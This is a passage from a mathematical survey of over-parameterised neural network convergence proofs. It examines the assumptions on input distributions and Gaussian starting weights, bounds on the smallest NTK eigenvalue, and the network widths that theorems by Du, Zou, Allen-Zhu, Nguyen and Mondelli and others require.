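By Markov's inequality, ‖Xu‖² exceeds ψ²s with probability at most 2^N·e^(−s).

There are infinitely many directions, so one cannot simply add up their failure probabilities. The usual remedy is a covering argument, which Vershynin sets out in detail. Choose as many unit vectors as possible with every two more than ½ apart. Every other unit vector then lies within ½ of a chosen one. Balls of radius ¼ around the chosen vectors do not overlap, and all of them fit into a ball of radius 5/4, which has 5^d times the volume of one small ball. So there are at most 5^d chosen vectors. Moving u by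 ½ changes Xu by at most ½‖X‖, so at least one chosen vector has ‖Xu‖ ≥ ½‖X‖. Adding up the failure probabilities over the chosen vectors gives

P(‖X‖² ≥ 4ψ²s) ≤ 5^d·2^N·e^(−s).

With s = d·log 5 + N·log 2 + τ, the right-hand side is e^(−τ). So except with probability e^(−τ),

‖X‖² ≤ ψ²·(6.5d + 2.8N + 4τ),

and ‖X‖ is of order √max(N, d). For uniform inputs with N = 10,000, d = 100 and τ = 10, the bound is about 76,000. The true value is close to (√N + √d)², or 12,100, so the argument loses a factor of six.

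This order is the smallest possible for any dataset. The squared lengths of the inputs add up to N·d, and X has at most min(N, d) non-zero singular values, so the largest squared singular value is at least max(N, d).

This bound uses the inputs' sub-Gaussian tails and their independence from one another. It does not require the inputs to have a fixed length or a high dimension. For this step, Nguyen and Mondelli also assume that the inputs have equal variance in all directions, but the calculation above works without this assumption.

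### Nearly orthogonal inputs

For two different inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, with xⱼ held fixed, ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/√d is the projection of xᵢ on a fixed unit vector, since xⱼ has length √d and is independent of xᵢ. This projection exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−t²/ψ²). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the probability that this happens for any pair is at most N²·exp(−t²/ψ²).

Let κ be the largest absolute cosine of the angle between two inputs. Solving for t shows that, except with probability p,

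κ ≤ ψ·√((2·log N + log(1/p))/d).

For uniform inputs with N = 10,000 and p = 1%, this gives κ ≤ 0.078 when d = 10,000, so all angles are within 4.5 degrees of a right angle. When d = 100, it gives only κ ≤ 0.78, and the bound allows two inputs to be as little as 38 degrees apart. For the inputs to be nearly orthogonal, d must be large compared with log N.

The fixed length matters here too, because light tails keep projections from being too large but still allow inputs to be arbitrarily small. For example, suppose an input equals zero half of the time and is otherwise √2 times a uniform point on the sphere. This input is sub-Gaussian, but about half of all inputs coincide at zero.

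### The smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel

For random starting weights, HHᵀ is a sum of m independent matrices, one for each hidden unit. Let G be the average of one of them. Its entry for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

Gᵢⱼ = E[φ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩)·φ(⟨w, xⱼ⟩)],

where w has independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d. As before, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G. Once m is large enough, s₀² is at least mλ/4, so what the inputs have to supply is a lower bound on λ.

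Theorem 3.3 of Nguyen and Mondelli, from 2020, provides one for independent sub-Gaussian inputs of length √d. The activation may be any non-linear function with |φ(x)| ≤ |x|, which includes the ReLU. For any fixed integer k ≥ 2, if N ≤ d^k, then

λ ≥ b₁ with probability at least 1 − 2N²·exp(−c₂·N^(4/(5k))),

where b₁ and c₂ do not depend on N or d.

The proof begins with the Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, which play the role for Gaussian variables that sines and cosines play for periodic functions. Write φ as a sum of μᵣ·hᵣ. Because each input has length √d, ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is a standard normal variable. For two such variables whose correlation is the cosine of the angle between the inputs, the average of hᵣ times hₛ is zero if r ≠ s, and the r-th power of the cosine if r = s. All cross terms therefore vanish, leaving

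Gᵢⱼ = Σᵣ μᵣ²·(⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/d)^r.

High powers are useful because they shrink small cosines and leave the 1s on the diagonal unchanged. Each term is a proper kernel because ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩^r is the inner product of two lists, one of all products of r entries of xᵢ and the other of all products of r entries of xⱼ. For r = 2, the list for the row (a, b) is (a², ab, ba, b²). If Pᵣ is the N by d^r matrix whose rows are the lists for the rows of X, then G is the sum over r of the matrices μᵣ²·PᵣPᵣᵀ/d^r. None of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalue of any one of them is a lower bound on λ.

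It remains to bound the smallest singular value of Pᵣ. For a vector z of length 1,

‖Pᵣᵀz‖² = d^r + Σ zᵢzⱼ·⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩^r,

where the sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The sum of the |zᵢ| is at most √N, so the second part is at least −N·(κd)^r. Hence

λ ≥ μᵣ²·(1 − N·κ^r).

For N = d = 10,000 and κ = 0.078, the bracket is negative for r = 2 but equals 0.62 for r = 4. The squared fourth coefficient of the ReLU is 0.0066, so λ is at least 0.004.

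In general, Nguyen and Mondelli choose r ≥ 10k with μᵣ ≠ 0. Such an r always exists, because only polynomials have finitely many non-zero coefficients, and no polynomial except a linear one satisfies |φ(x)| ≤ |x|. They then require N·κ^r ≤ ¾, which fails with probability at most 2N²·exp(−c₂·d·N^(−2/r)). Since d ≥ N^(1/k) and r ≥ 10k, c₂·d·N^(−2/r) is at least c₂·N^(1/k − 1/(5k)) = c₂·N^(4/(5k)). Cutting off the infinite series introduces another factor of two, which gives the constant b₁ = μᵣ²/8.

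### How large the constant is

For the ReLU with k = 2, setting r = 20 gives b₁ of about 10⁻⁵. The probability bound can also be uninformative at moderate sizes. For uniform inputs with N = 10,000 and d = 100, the tail bound used above gives a failure probability of at most 100. At N = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, the bound is below 10⁻²⁶.

There is a trade-off between the lower bound on the eigenvalue and the probability that the bound holds. For N = 10,000 and d = 100, the earlier bound κ ≤ 0.78 holds with probability 99%. Taking r = 42 then makes N·κ^r about 0.36 and gives λ ≥ 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. Summing all terms from r = 42 onwards, instead of keeping only one, improves the bound to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

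The proof accounts for only part of this smallness. With d = 100, the terms for r = 0, 1 and 2 together have rank at most 5,150. If N = 10,000, at least 4,850 perpendicular directions remain, where only the terms from r = 4 upwards contribute (the ReLU's coefficient for r = 3 is zero). Those terms add 0.0113 to each diagonal entry, so their eigenvalues sum to 113, and the average over the remaining directions is at most 0.023. Hence λ ≤ 0.023 for any 10,000 inputs of length √d in 100 dimensions, whether or not they are sub-Gaussian.

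The previous section's figure of 400,000 hidden units is based on the assumption that s₀² = m. With s₀² at most about 0.023m, the same condition requires at least 44 million hidden units. The constant b₁ depends on N and d only through k, which is determined by how large a power of d is needed to reach N.

Polaczyk and Cyranka make this dependence explicit for the ReLU. They set d = N^δ₀ and require all inner products to stay below d^(3/4). With r = 4⌈(1+δ₀)/δ₀⌉, N·κ^r is at most N^(−δ₀). They show that the squared ReLU coefficients fall like r^(−2.5), so λ is at least a constant times δ₀^2.5. If the dimension grows like N^0.1, the factor δ₀^2.5 is about 0.003. Inputs in a fixed dimension correspond to δ₀ = 0, where this result gives no positive lower bound on λ.

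For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, Nguyen and Mondelli prove a sharper bound on Pᵣ that works with r = 2 up to N = c₁d², for some constant c₁ below 1. This raises λ to at least 0.02 in that range. The general argument with r = 2 works only for N < d. The constant c₁ must actually be below about ½, because P₂ has only d(d+1)/2 different columns.

### Which assumptions could be weaker

For the ReLU, fixing the input length is mostly a convenience. Doubling an input doubles every hidden output, so unequal lengths only rescale the rows and columns of G. It is enough for every length to lie between two fixed multiples of √d, as happens with high probability for Gaussian inputs. Other activations respond differently to inputs of different lengths, so the coefficients μᵣ vary with the input's length. Nguyen and Mondelli therefore keep the length fixed, though any length works if the variance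 of W is adjusted to match.

The tails can be somewhat heavier too. Suppose the inputs have length √d, mean zero and a bounded sub-exponential norm. The covering argument fails because the square of a sub-exponential variable may have no finite exponential moment, but a deeper inequality that Nguyen and Mondelli use for their result on the sphere still gives ‖X‖² of order max(N, d). In the argument for near-orthogonality, exp(−t²/ψ²) becomes exp(−t/ψ), so κ grows with log N instead of √(log N). Repeating the proof of Theorem 3.3 with this weaker tail changes the failure probability from N²·exp(−c·N^(4/(5k))) to N²·exp(−c·N^(2/(5k))), up to constants, and leaves the lower bound on λ unchanged. Sub-Gaussian tails are therefore sufficient but not necessary for the two estimates, though inputs with infinite moments are harder to handle.

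### Lipschitz concentration and deep networks

A sub-Gaussian norm controls only linear functions of the input. In a deep network, the second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first, which are non-linear functions of x, and a proof has to show that these are spread out as well. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* therefore assumes Lipschitz concentration. A function f has Lipschitz constant ℓ if moving its input by a distance of 1 changes its value by at most ℓ. The assumption is that, for every such function,

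P(|f(x) − E f(x)| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−c·t²/ℓ²),

with the same c in all dimensions. Any Lipschitz function of x, such as the vector of hidden outputs, inherits the property with a different constant. The argument for near-orthogonality can then be repeated layer by layer.

Lipschitz concentration implies that x minus its mean is sub-Gaussian, because linear functions are Lipschitz. For inputs with mean zero, it is therefore a stronger assumption than sub-Gaussianity. But it doesn't limit the mean. For example, the inputs in the third test case satisfy Lipschitz concentration if their random part is uniform on a sphere, even though their sub-Gaussian norm grows like √d.

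The converse fails for vectors of random signs, which are sub-Gaussian but do not satisfy Lipschitz concentration. The distance from x to the nearest sign vector whose entries sum to zero or less is a function of x with Lipschitz constant 1, and it is zero for at least half of all sign vectors. Lipschitz concentration would therefore keep typical distances bounded as d grows. But if the entries of x sum to a positive even number j, reaching such a vector takes j/2 sign changes, so the distance is √(2j). Typical sums are of order √d, so typical distances are of order d^(1/4). For d = 10,000 and a sum of 100, the distance is about 14.

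*Tight Bounds* nevertheless lists the uniform distribution on the binary hypercube among its examples, as does *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022). This example appears to be wrong under the usual Euclidean distance. Their other examples include Gaussian vectors, the sphere and the solid cube, which do have the property. Both papers also include images from a generative adversarial network, a network that turns Gaussian noise into artificial data. This example is correct only if the generator's Lipschitz constant stays bounded, since c shrinks as the square of that constant grows.

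*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* considers deep ReLU networks of fixed depth with LeCun initialisation, trained on N samples. It shows that a single layer with roughly N units, at any position, is enough to make the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK at initialisation of the order of that layer's width. The layers before it can be much narrower, but their widths and the input dimension must be at least some small power of N. The result covers only initialisation and does not prove that training converges.

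The inputs need not have mean zero, and the proof could not assume this for the later layers anyway, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a large common mean. The remedy is to remove from each vector its component along the mean. This can only lower the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products, and the same holds for the entrywise powers of that matrix. What remains is nearly orthogonal, and the earlier argument applies. (The original 2021 publication contained an error in this step, which a 2022 version corrected without changing the main results.)

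For the third test case, this gives λ ≥ μᵣ²·2^(−r)·(1 − N·κ^r), where κ now refers to the random parts of the inputs. The factor 2^(−r) appears because those parts have half the squared length. So a common mean lowers s₀² by a constant factor but leaves its order in m unchanged. It makes the starting condition harder to satisfy mainly through its effect on ‖X‖.

Bombari and colleagues use Lipschitz concentration to go below N units per layer, where s₀ is zero and only other parts of the NTK can keep its smallest eigenvalue above zero. They consider deep networks with smooth activations, in which each layer is at most a constant factor wider than the one before. The part of the NTK that comes from the weights between the last two hidden layers has no small eigenvalues once the number of those weights exceeds N by a logarithmic factor, so about √N units per layer can be enough. The derivatives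 with respect to these weights are products of two functions of the same input, so bounds on linear projections are not enough to control their tails.

If all layers are as wide as the input, the theorem requires d² to exceed N, up to a logarithmic factor. Bombari and colleagues point out that d² exceeds N in common image datasets. MNIST (handwritten digits) has N = 60,000 and d = 784, so d² is about 615,000. CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) has N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so d² is about 9.4 million. But the logarithmic factor is (log N)⁸, which is about 200 million for MNIST. With that factor included, d² for MNIST is too small by a factor of about 20 million. The comparison therefore supports the scaling with N and d but does not show that the theorem applies to these datasets.

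## Gaussian starting weights

The lower bound on λ in the previous section depends mostly on the inputs, but its Hermite expansion also relies on Gaussian weights. Proofs must also use the distribution of the weights to bound ‖W‖_F, ‖V‖_F and the initial loss, and to show that finitely many hidden units behave like the average over infinitely many. Some proofs also rely on few hidden units starting close to the point where they switch on or off, and on each layer's weights being independent of the layers before it.

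### Rotation invariance and the kernel formula

Let w be a row of W, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. For a fixed x, the product w·x is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal, with variance ‖x‖²/d. The direction of x makes no difference, a property called rotation invariance. For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ of length √d at an angle θ, the products w·xᵢ and w·xⱼ are jointly normal with correlation cos θ, so Gᵢⱼ depends only on θ.

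For the ReLU, the dependence has a closed form:

Gᵢⱼ = (sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/(2π).

The formula can be derived in the plane of the two inputs, because only the part of w in that plane affects the hidden outputs. After multiplication by √d, that part has two independent standard normal coordinates, so its direction is uniform and its squared length averages 2 whatever the direction. If it makes an angle t with the first input, the product of the two hidden outputs is its squared length times cos t·cos(t − θ) when both cosines are positive, and zero otherwise. The integral of cos t·cos(t − θ) from θ − π/2 to π/2 is ½(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ). Multiplying by 2 and dividing by 2π gives the formula. The terms that Zou and colleagues compute in a lemma on neighbouring inputs add up to the same expression.

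Unit inputs with standard Gaussian weights give the same values as inputs of length √d with LeCun weights. For two orthogonal unit inputs, the off-diagonal entries of G have θ = π/2, and the formula gives 1/(2π), or 0.159. The diagonal entries have θ = 0 and equal 0.5. The eigenvalues of G are therefore 0.66 and 0.34, and the smallest, λ, is 0.34 for any number of mutually orthogonal inputs. For two inputs 10 degrees apart, λ is 0.0073, about 47 times smaller.

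The same picture shows that a unit is active on both inputs with probability (π − θ)/(2π), which is one quarter for orthogonal inputs. Proofs about training only W use this formula because the first layer's part of the NTK depends on which units are active, not on the size of their outputs.

In the Hermite expansion, rotation invariance ensures that every input has the same coefficients μᵣ. Polaczyk and Cyranka compute them for the ReLU. For even r from 2 upwards,

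μᵣ² = ((r − 3)!!)²/(2π·r!),

where n!! is the product n(n − 2)(n − 4)… down to 1, and (−1)!! counts as 1. This gives 0.080 for r = 2 and 0.00008 for r = 20. For orthogonal inputs all terms except r = 0 vanish, and μ₀² is indeed 1/(2π).

The ReLU formula also holds when w is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. G is exactly the same because the length of w only scales the ReLU's output, and the squared length of a LeCun row averages 1. But the entries of a row drawn from the sphere are not independent. By a theorem of Maxwell, the Gaussian is the only rotation-invariant distribution with independent entries. With any other independent entries, G depends on the coordinates of the inputs as well as on the angles between them.

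### The size of the weights and the initial loss

The typical relative deviation of ‖W‖_F² from its average, m, is √(2/(dm)). For d = 100 and m = 10,000, this is 0.14%, so ‖W‖_F is typically within about 0.1 of 100. ‖V‖_F² is a sum of only m squares, so its relative deviation is larger, at 1.4%.

The operator norm ‖W‖ is much smaller than the Frobenius norm. By a standard bound for Gaussian matrices, proved in Vershynin's notes, it is at most 1 + √(m/d) + u/√d with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−u²/2). In the example, ‖W‖ is at most 11.4 with probability at least 99.93%. Polaczyk and Cyranka's starting condition contains the Frobenius norm, and Nguyen and Mondelli's contains the operator norm. Each norm would keep the same order if the entries had another light-tailed distribution.

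The initial loss fluctuates more. Polaczyk and Cyranka hold H fixed and treat the length of the output vector HV as a function of V alone. Moving V by 1 changes this length by at most ‖H‖_F, and Gaussian concentration limits how far such a function can exceed its average. For a single output, they obtain

‖HV‖ ≤ 2·√(log N/m)·‖H‖_F

with probability at least 1 − 1/√N. Since ‖H‖_F² is about Nm/2, this allows a squared length of 18N for N = 10,000, although the average is N/2. The failure probability is 1%, whereas the failure probabilities for ‖W‖_F and ‖V‖_F are exponentially small.

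Averaging over many inputs doesn't remove this fluctuation, because all inputs share the same V. Hidden outputs are never negative and average 0.40, so every network output contains the same term, 0.40 times the sum of the entries of V. For nearly orthogonal inputs, this random term accounts for about a third of the average squared output.

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) removes the randomness in the initial output by duplicating every hidden unit and giving the two copies output weights of +1 and −1. The initial output is then exactly zero, so the initial error depends only on the labels.

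### From the average kernel to a finite network

We still need to prove the previous section's claim that s₀² is at least mλ/4 once m is large enough. Each hidden unit contributes a term hhᵀ to HHᵀ, where h lists the unit's outputs on the N inputs.

Comparing HHᵀ/m with G entry by entry is wasteful. Each entry is off by about 1/√m, and N² such errors could together shift an eigenvalue by N/√m, so the argument requires a width of order N²/λ². The matrix Chernoff inequality treats the matrix as a whole. *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010) proves it for independent random matrices that have no negative eigenvalues and no eigenvalue above a fixed number B. If M is the smallest eigenvalue of the sum's average, the smallest eigenvalue of an N by N sum falls below M/2 with probability at most

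N·exp(−0.153·M/B).

*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) says that bounding the smallest eigenvalue of such a sum has "a special character". One reason is that an unusually large term can raise eigenvalues but never lower them, so the smallest eigenvalue can be too small only when there are too few ordinary terms.

The Chernoff inequality does not apply directly, because the only non-zero eigenvalue of hhᵀ is ‖h‖², which has no upper bound when the weights are Gaussian. Polaczyk and Cyranka therefore truncate by discarding every unit with ‖h‖ above some threshold t. Discarding units can only lower the eigenvalues of HHᵀ, so a lower bound for the remaining units also holds for the full set. The threshold must be high enough for the truncated average to keep at least half of λ. The Chernoff inequality with B = t² then gives s₀² ≥ mλ/4.

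The published proof sets the truncation threshold for ‖h‖ too low. It uses t² = 4b·log(12b/λ), where b = ‖X‖²/d, because it applies Gaussian concentration as though ‖h‖ had mean zero, when ‖h‖² actually averages N/2. For uniform inputs with N = d = 10,000, b is about 4 and the previous section gave λ ≥ 0.004. With λ = 0.004, the threshold is 12, but ‖h‖ is typically 71 with a standard deviation of at most 2, so the truncation would discard practically every unit.

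A higher threshold repairs the argument. With t² = 2N, truncation lowers the eigenvalues of the average kernel by at most (2N + 8b)·exp(−N/(4b)). This is negligible for large d, because N/b is at least a constant times d when N ≥ d. The Chernoff inequality then gives s₀² ≥ mλ/4, except with probability p, once

m ≥ 26·N·log(N/p)/λ.

When d is a power of N, the published lemma requires little more than N units, and the repair increases this by a logarithmic factor. The convergence theorem's width of N^1.25 is unaffected, since it grows faster than N·log N. In the example with p = 1%, the repaired bound is about 900 million units, while the starting condition requires at least 2 billion for the same λ. The simpler starting condition, s₀² > 2·‖X‖·‖r₀‖, requires a width only of order N, which is less than the Chernoff step requires.

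*Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) finds the same scaling for networks trained to satisfy differential equations. Without normalisation by the sample size, its matrix Chernoff argument requires a width of order N·log(N/p)/λ, while entrywise bounds require N²·log(N/p)/λ². For N = 10,000 and λ = 0.004, the second width is 2.5 million times the first, ignoring constants.

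Zhu proves convergence for smooth, bounded activations when the hidden units are drawn independently from any distribution, Gaussian or not. The Lean proof assistant has checked the proof. Because the activation is bounded, the proof needs no truncation. The distribution matters only through the smallest eigenvalue of the expected NTK, which the theorem assumes is positive. Zhu gives an example where this assumption fails. If every weight and bias starts at zero and the activation is tanh, the expected NTK is XXᵀ, which is singular whenever N > d. Gaussian weights are therefore useful here because they are known to make this eigenvalue positive, not because they concentrate unusually well.

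Zhu also calculates the widths for tanh with 16 random inputs in eight dimensions. The concentration step requires about 200 million units, partly because it uses matrix Bernstein, an inequality that controls deviations in both directions and gives a width of order N²/λ². A sharper variance estimate, not yet in the theorem, would make this width about 50 times smaller. But the condition that keeps the kernel close to its starting value requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units, so better concentration alone would not help much.

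### How many units can switch

A hidden unit's output changes gradually with its weights, but its derivative jumps when the unit switches on or off. Polaczyk and Cyranka's main theorem avoids these jumps by relying only on HHᵀ, whereas proofs about training only W have to deal with them.

If a neuron's weight vector w moves by a distance of at most R, then w·x changes by at most R for an input x of length 1, so the neuron can switch on or off at x only if |w·x| ≤ R at the start. When the starting weights are standard Gaussian, w·x is initially a standard normal variable, whose density never exceeds 1/√(2π). The interval from −R to R has length 2R, so the probability that the neuron can switch is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8% for R = 0.01.

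With LeCun weights and inputs of length √d, w·x is again standard normal, but moving w by a distance R can change it by up to R√d. For d = 100 and R = 0.01, up to 8% of units can switch. The same R is a larger relative change here because the rows of W have length about 1 instead of 10.

This estimate largely explains the width of N⁶ in Du and colleagues' 2018 theorem. They freeze V at random signs and divide the output by √m, so each row of W has a gradient of length at most √(N/m)·‖r‖. Let λ_W be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected first-layer part of the NTK. If the kernel keeps at least half of λ_W, the errors decay like exp(−λ_W·t/2), and each row moves by at most

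R = 2·√(N/m)·‖r₀‖/λ_W,

which is about 2N/(λ_W·√m) when ‖r₀‖ is about √N. An entry of the kernel changes only through units that switch on one of its two inputs, so its average change is at most 1.6R. Summed over N² entries, this is 1.6·N²·R, which must stay below a fraction of λ_W. Hence R must be of order λ_W/N², and m of order N⁶/λ_W⁴. Markov's inequality, which turns averages into probabilities for both the switching and the initial loss, adds the factor 1/p³.

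That count allows every unit to move by the full R. Bounding the total movement D, the Frobenius norm of the change in W, gives a tighter bound, because units that start further from zero must move further to switch. Polaczyk and Cyranka reproduce two lemmas of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi that do this. For every input, the k-th smallest value of |w·x| among the m units is at least k/(2m), except with probability N·exp(−k/6). If more than 2k units switched for some input, more than k of them would have started at least that far from zero, and D would exceed √k·k/(2m). So the number of units that switch is at most of order (mD)^(2/3) + log N. For m = 10,000, N = 1,000 and D = 1, at most 1,640 units switch for any input.

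With this count, Polaczyk and Cyranka prove convergence when only W is trained, for inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere and d between √N and N. They require a width of order N⁵/d⁴, slightly larger than the N⁴/d³ they report for Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's own theorem. Both widths are close to N when d is close to N, and rise to N³ and N^2.5 respectively when d is √N.

These bounds rely on w·x having limited density near zero, which light tails do not guarantee. For example, if the weights are random signs and the input is proportional to (1, 1, 0, …, 0), w·x is zero with probability 1/2.

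### Deep networks, one layer at a time

Beyond the first hidden layer, a layer's inputs depend on random weights. But the weights of different layers are independent, so once we fix the weights of the earlier layers, the next layer's inputs are fixed vectors and its weights still have their original Gaussian distribution. Everything above then applies to that layer, and we add up the failure probabilities over all layers.

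Zou and colleagues carry this out in their 2018 paper for classifiers with L hidden layers of similar width m. The inputs have length 1, the hidden weights have variance 2/m, and half of the output weights are +1 and half −1. Inputs with different labels must be at least a distance δ apart. Their Theorem 5.1 lists eight properties that the starting weights have with probability at least 1 − p:

1. Every layer's output has length close to 1, and every weight matrix has an operator norm below a constant.
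2. After rescaling to length 1, the outputs for inputs with different labels stay at least δ/2 apart at every layer.
3. The network's initial outputs are at most of order √(log(N/p)).
4. For each input and layer, at most 2β·m^1.5 units receive a value between −β and β.
5. Several consecutive layers together stretch a vector by a factor of at most order L.
6. A vector with few non-zero entries has only a small effect on the network's output.
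7. Such a vector also has only a small effect on any small group of units in a later layer.
8. Whatever non-negative weights one gives to the examples, at least a constant times mδ/N units in the last hidden layer have a gradient that is not too small.

The rest of their convergence proof uses only these properties. For the lengths in property 1, suppose the previous layer's output has length ℓ. Each unit in the next layer receives an independent normal variable with variance 2ℓ²/m. The ReLU removes half the squared length on average, so the expected squared length of the new output is again ℓ². If the weights had variance 1/m instead of 2/m, the expected squared length would halve at every layer and fall by a factor of about 1,000 after ten layers. The relative error per layer is of order √(log(NL/p)/m), and these errors add up over the L layers. For L = 10, N = 10,000 and p = 1%, keeping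 the total below 0.1 takes about 160,000 units per layer, ignoring constants.

Property 2 follows from the kernel formula. For two inputs at a small angle θ, one layer multiplies the distance between them by about 1 − θ/(3π), a reduction of about 1% at θ = 0.1. The theorem assumes that δ is at most a small constant divided by L, which keeps the total reduction across layers below one half. The random fluctuations must also be small compared with δ², which requires a width of order L⁴/δ⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

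In Property 5, the weights that multiply the vector also determine which units are active. Zou and colleagues handle this dependence by splitting the vector into a part along the layer's input x and a part perpendicular to it. The products of a Gaussian weight vector w with perpendicular vectors are independent, so the pattern of active units does not affect the products with the perpendicular part. On average, exactly half of the squared length remains. Every symmetric distribution gives the same half if w·x is never exactly zero, because replacing w by −w swaps active and inactive units and leaves (w·v)² unchanged for any vector v.

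Property 8 uses the perpendicular split in a way that is harder to replace. Suppose the first example has the largest weight, and write w as a multiple u of that example's direction plus a perpendicular part. The proof uses units with u close to zero whose perpendicular part keeps them clearly on or off for every example at least δ away from the first. Changing the sign of u then changes whether the unit is on for the first example, but not for the distant ones. Examples closer than δ have the same label as the first, so their contributions cannot cancel its contribution. The gradients for the two signs of u therefore differ by at least the first example's weight, so at least one of them has size at least half that weight.

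A random unit works this way with probability at least δ/(18.7·N). For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about one in 190,000. Enough units must start near zero for property 8 to hold, but not so many that property 4 fails.

The layer-by-layer argument covers only the start of training, because after the first step every layer's weights depend on the data and on the other layers. It also requires a separate weight matrix for each layer, so it does not apply directly to recurrent networks, which reuse one matrix. For the rest of training, Zou and colleagues rely on the weight matrices staying within a distance τ of their starting values, where at most order L^(4/3)·τ^(2/3)·m units switch on or off per layer and input. The largest τ their proof allows shrinks as N⁻⁹. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the resulting width is of order N²⁶·L³⁸/(δ⁸ε), where ε is the target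 loss.

In the table, "light-tailed" means independent sub-Gaussian entries with mean zero and the same variance as the Gaussian ones.

| Property of Gaussian weights | Use in the proofs | Would any light-tailed distribution do? |
|---|---|---|
| w·x depends only on the length of x | Closed formula for G, Hermite expansion, distances between outputs in deep networks | No, the Gaussian formula is needed, though uniform directions give the same G for the ReLU |
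| ‖W‖, ‖W‖_F and ‖V‖_F are close to their typical values | Sizes in the starting condition | Yes |
| Initial outputs are moderate | Bound on the initial loss | Yes |
| Hidden units are independent and very long columns of H are rare | Matrix Chernoff with truncation, which gives s₀² ≥ mλ/4 | Yes, if λ is positive |
| Few units start near zero | Limit on switching units | No, but any distribution that gives w·x a bounded density near zero would do |
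| Enough units start near zero, with independent perpendicular parts | Lower bound on the gradient in deep classifiers | No, the proof uses the Gaussian split |
| Layers are independent of one another | Layer-by-layer argument | Yes for fixing the earlier layers, but each layer's bounds still require the properties above |

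## Inputs that are only required to be distinct

Most of the previous section's estimates for Gaussian weights hold for any fixed inputs, so a convergence theorem can require only that the inputs be distinct. The constant lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue that high-dimensional sub-Gaussian inputs provide is then no longer guaranteed, and the eigenvalue depends on the distance between the closest two inputs. Inputs have length 1 in this section unless stated otherwise.

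### No two inputs parallel

In their 2018 theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Du and colleagues train only W. In the expected first-layer part of the NTK, whose smallest eigenvalue is λ_W, the entry for two inputs at an angle θ is

cos θ·(π − θ)/(2π).

If no two inputs are parallel, λ_W is positive. At the width from the previous section, of order N⁶/(λ_W⁴·p³), the squared error at time t under gradient flow is at most exp(−λ_W·t) times its initial value, with probability at least 1 − p. Gradient descent with a step size of order λ_W/N² also converges exponentially, and reducing the error by a fixed factor takes on the order of N²/λ_W² steps. Training both layers under gradient flow increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor.

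λ_W is positive if no two inputs are parallel. If it were zero, the matrix would have an eigenvector z with eigenvalue zero, and for almost every weight vector w, the sum of zᵢxᵢ over the inputs on which w is active would be zero. When w crosses the plane perpendicular to one input xᵢ, at a point that lies on no other input's plane, only the term zᵢxᵢ enters or leaves the sum, so zᵢ must be zero. Because no two inputs are parallel, the planes are all different and this argument applies to every input. Then z would be zero, which contradicts its being an eigenvector.

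Opposite inputs count as parallel, and they cause a problem of their own. Since φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, a network without biases satisfies

f(x) − f(−x) = V·W·x,

which is linear in x. Take the three opposite pairs ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) and ±(1, 1)/√2 in the plane. If the network outputs zero on the first four inputs, it must give the same output on the last two. It therefore cannot fit labels of 1 and 0 there, however wide it is. In d dimensions, any d + 1 opposite pairs impose a constraint of this kind. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid it by giving every input the same last coordinate, 1/√2. This coordinate acts as a bias, and no two inputs can then be opposite.

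Du and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 random points from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. Wider networks converged faster, and fewer of their units switched on or off. Such points are nearly orthogonal, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when inputs are close together.

### How the width grows as inputs approach each other

For two inputs separated by a small angle θ, λ_W is about θ/(2π). The smallest eigenvalue λ of the expected HHᵀ per hidden unit is much smaller, about θ²/4. At one degree, λ_W is 0.0029 and λ is 0.000076.

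The first-layer part of the NTK separates near-duplicates better than the hidden outputs do because the ReLU has a kink. When an input moves by a small angle θ, each hidden output changes by order θ, which contributes order θ² to a squared distance. But a fraction θ/π of the hidden units are on for one input and off for the other, and the derivatives with respect to those units' incoming weights change by an amount that does not shrink with θ.

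Adding inputs cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue λ_W, so the closest pair gives an upper bound for the whole dataset. In *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Zou and Gu use a lower bound from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. If the inputs have a common last coordinate and are at least δ apart, λ_W is at least a constant times δ/N². The upper bound is also proportional to δ, so no general lower bound can have a better power of δ, though the factor N² may be too pessimistic. Substituting the lower bound into the width N⁶/λ_W⁴ gives N¹⁴/δ⁴.

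For deep networks, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality that depends on δ. With a single output, the squared length of the gradient near initialisation is at least a constant times mδ/N² times the loss. This bound does not depend on the input dimension d. The network must also be wide enough to keep the weights near initialisation, and the required width is much more sensitive to δ than the inequality is.

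The table gives the results for one hidden layer and one output, without constants and logarithms. The last two columns use N = 10,000 and δ = 0.1.

| Theorem | Width | Steps | Width in the example | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018 | N²⁴/δ⁸ | N⁶/δ² | 10¹⁰⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Du and colleagues, 2018, with the floor for λ_W | N¹⁴/δ⁴ | N⁶/δ² | 10⁶⁰ | 10²⁶ |
| Zou and Gu, 2019 | N⁸/δ⁴ | N²/δ | 10³⁶ | 10⁹ |

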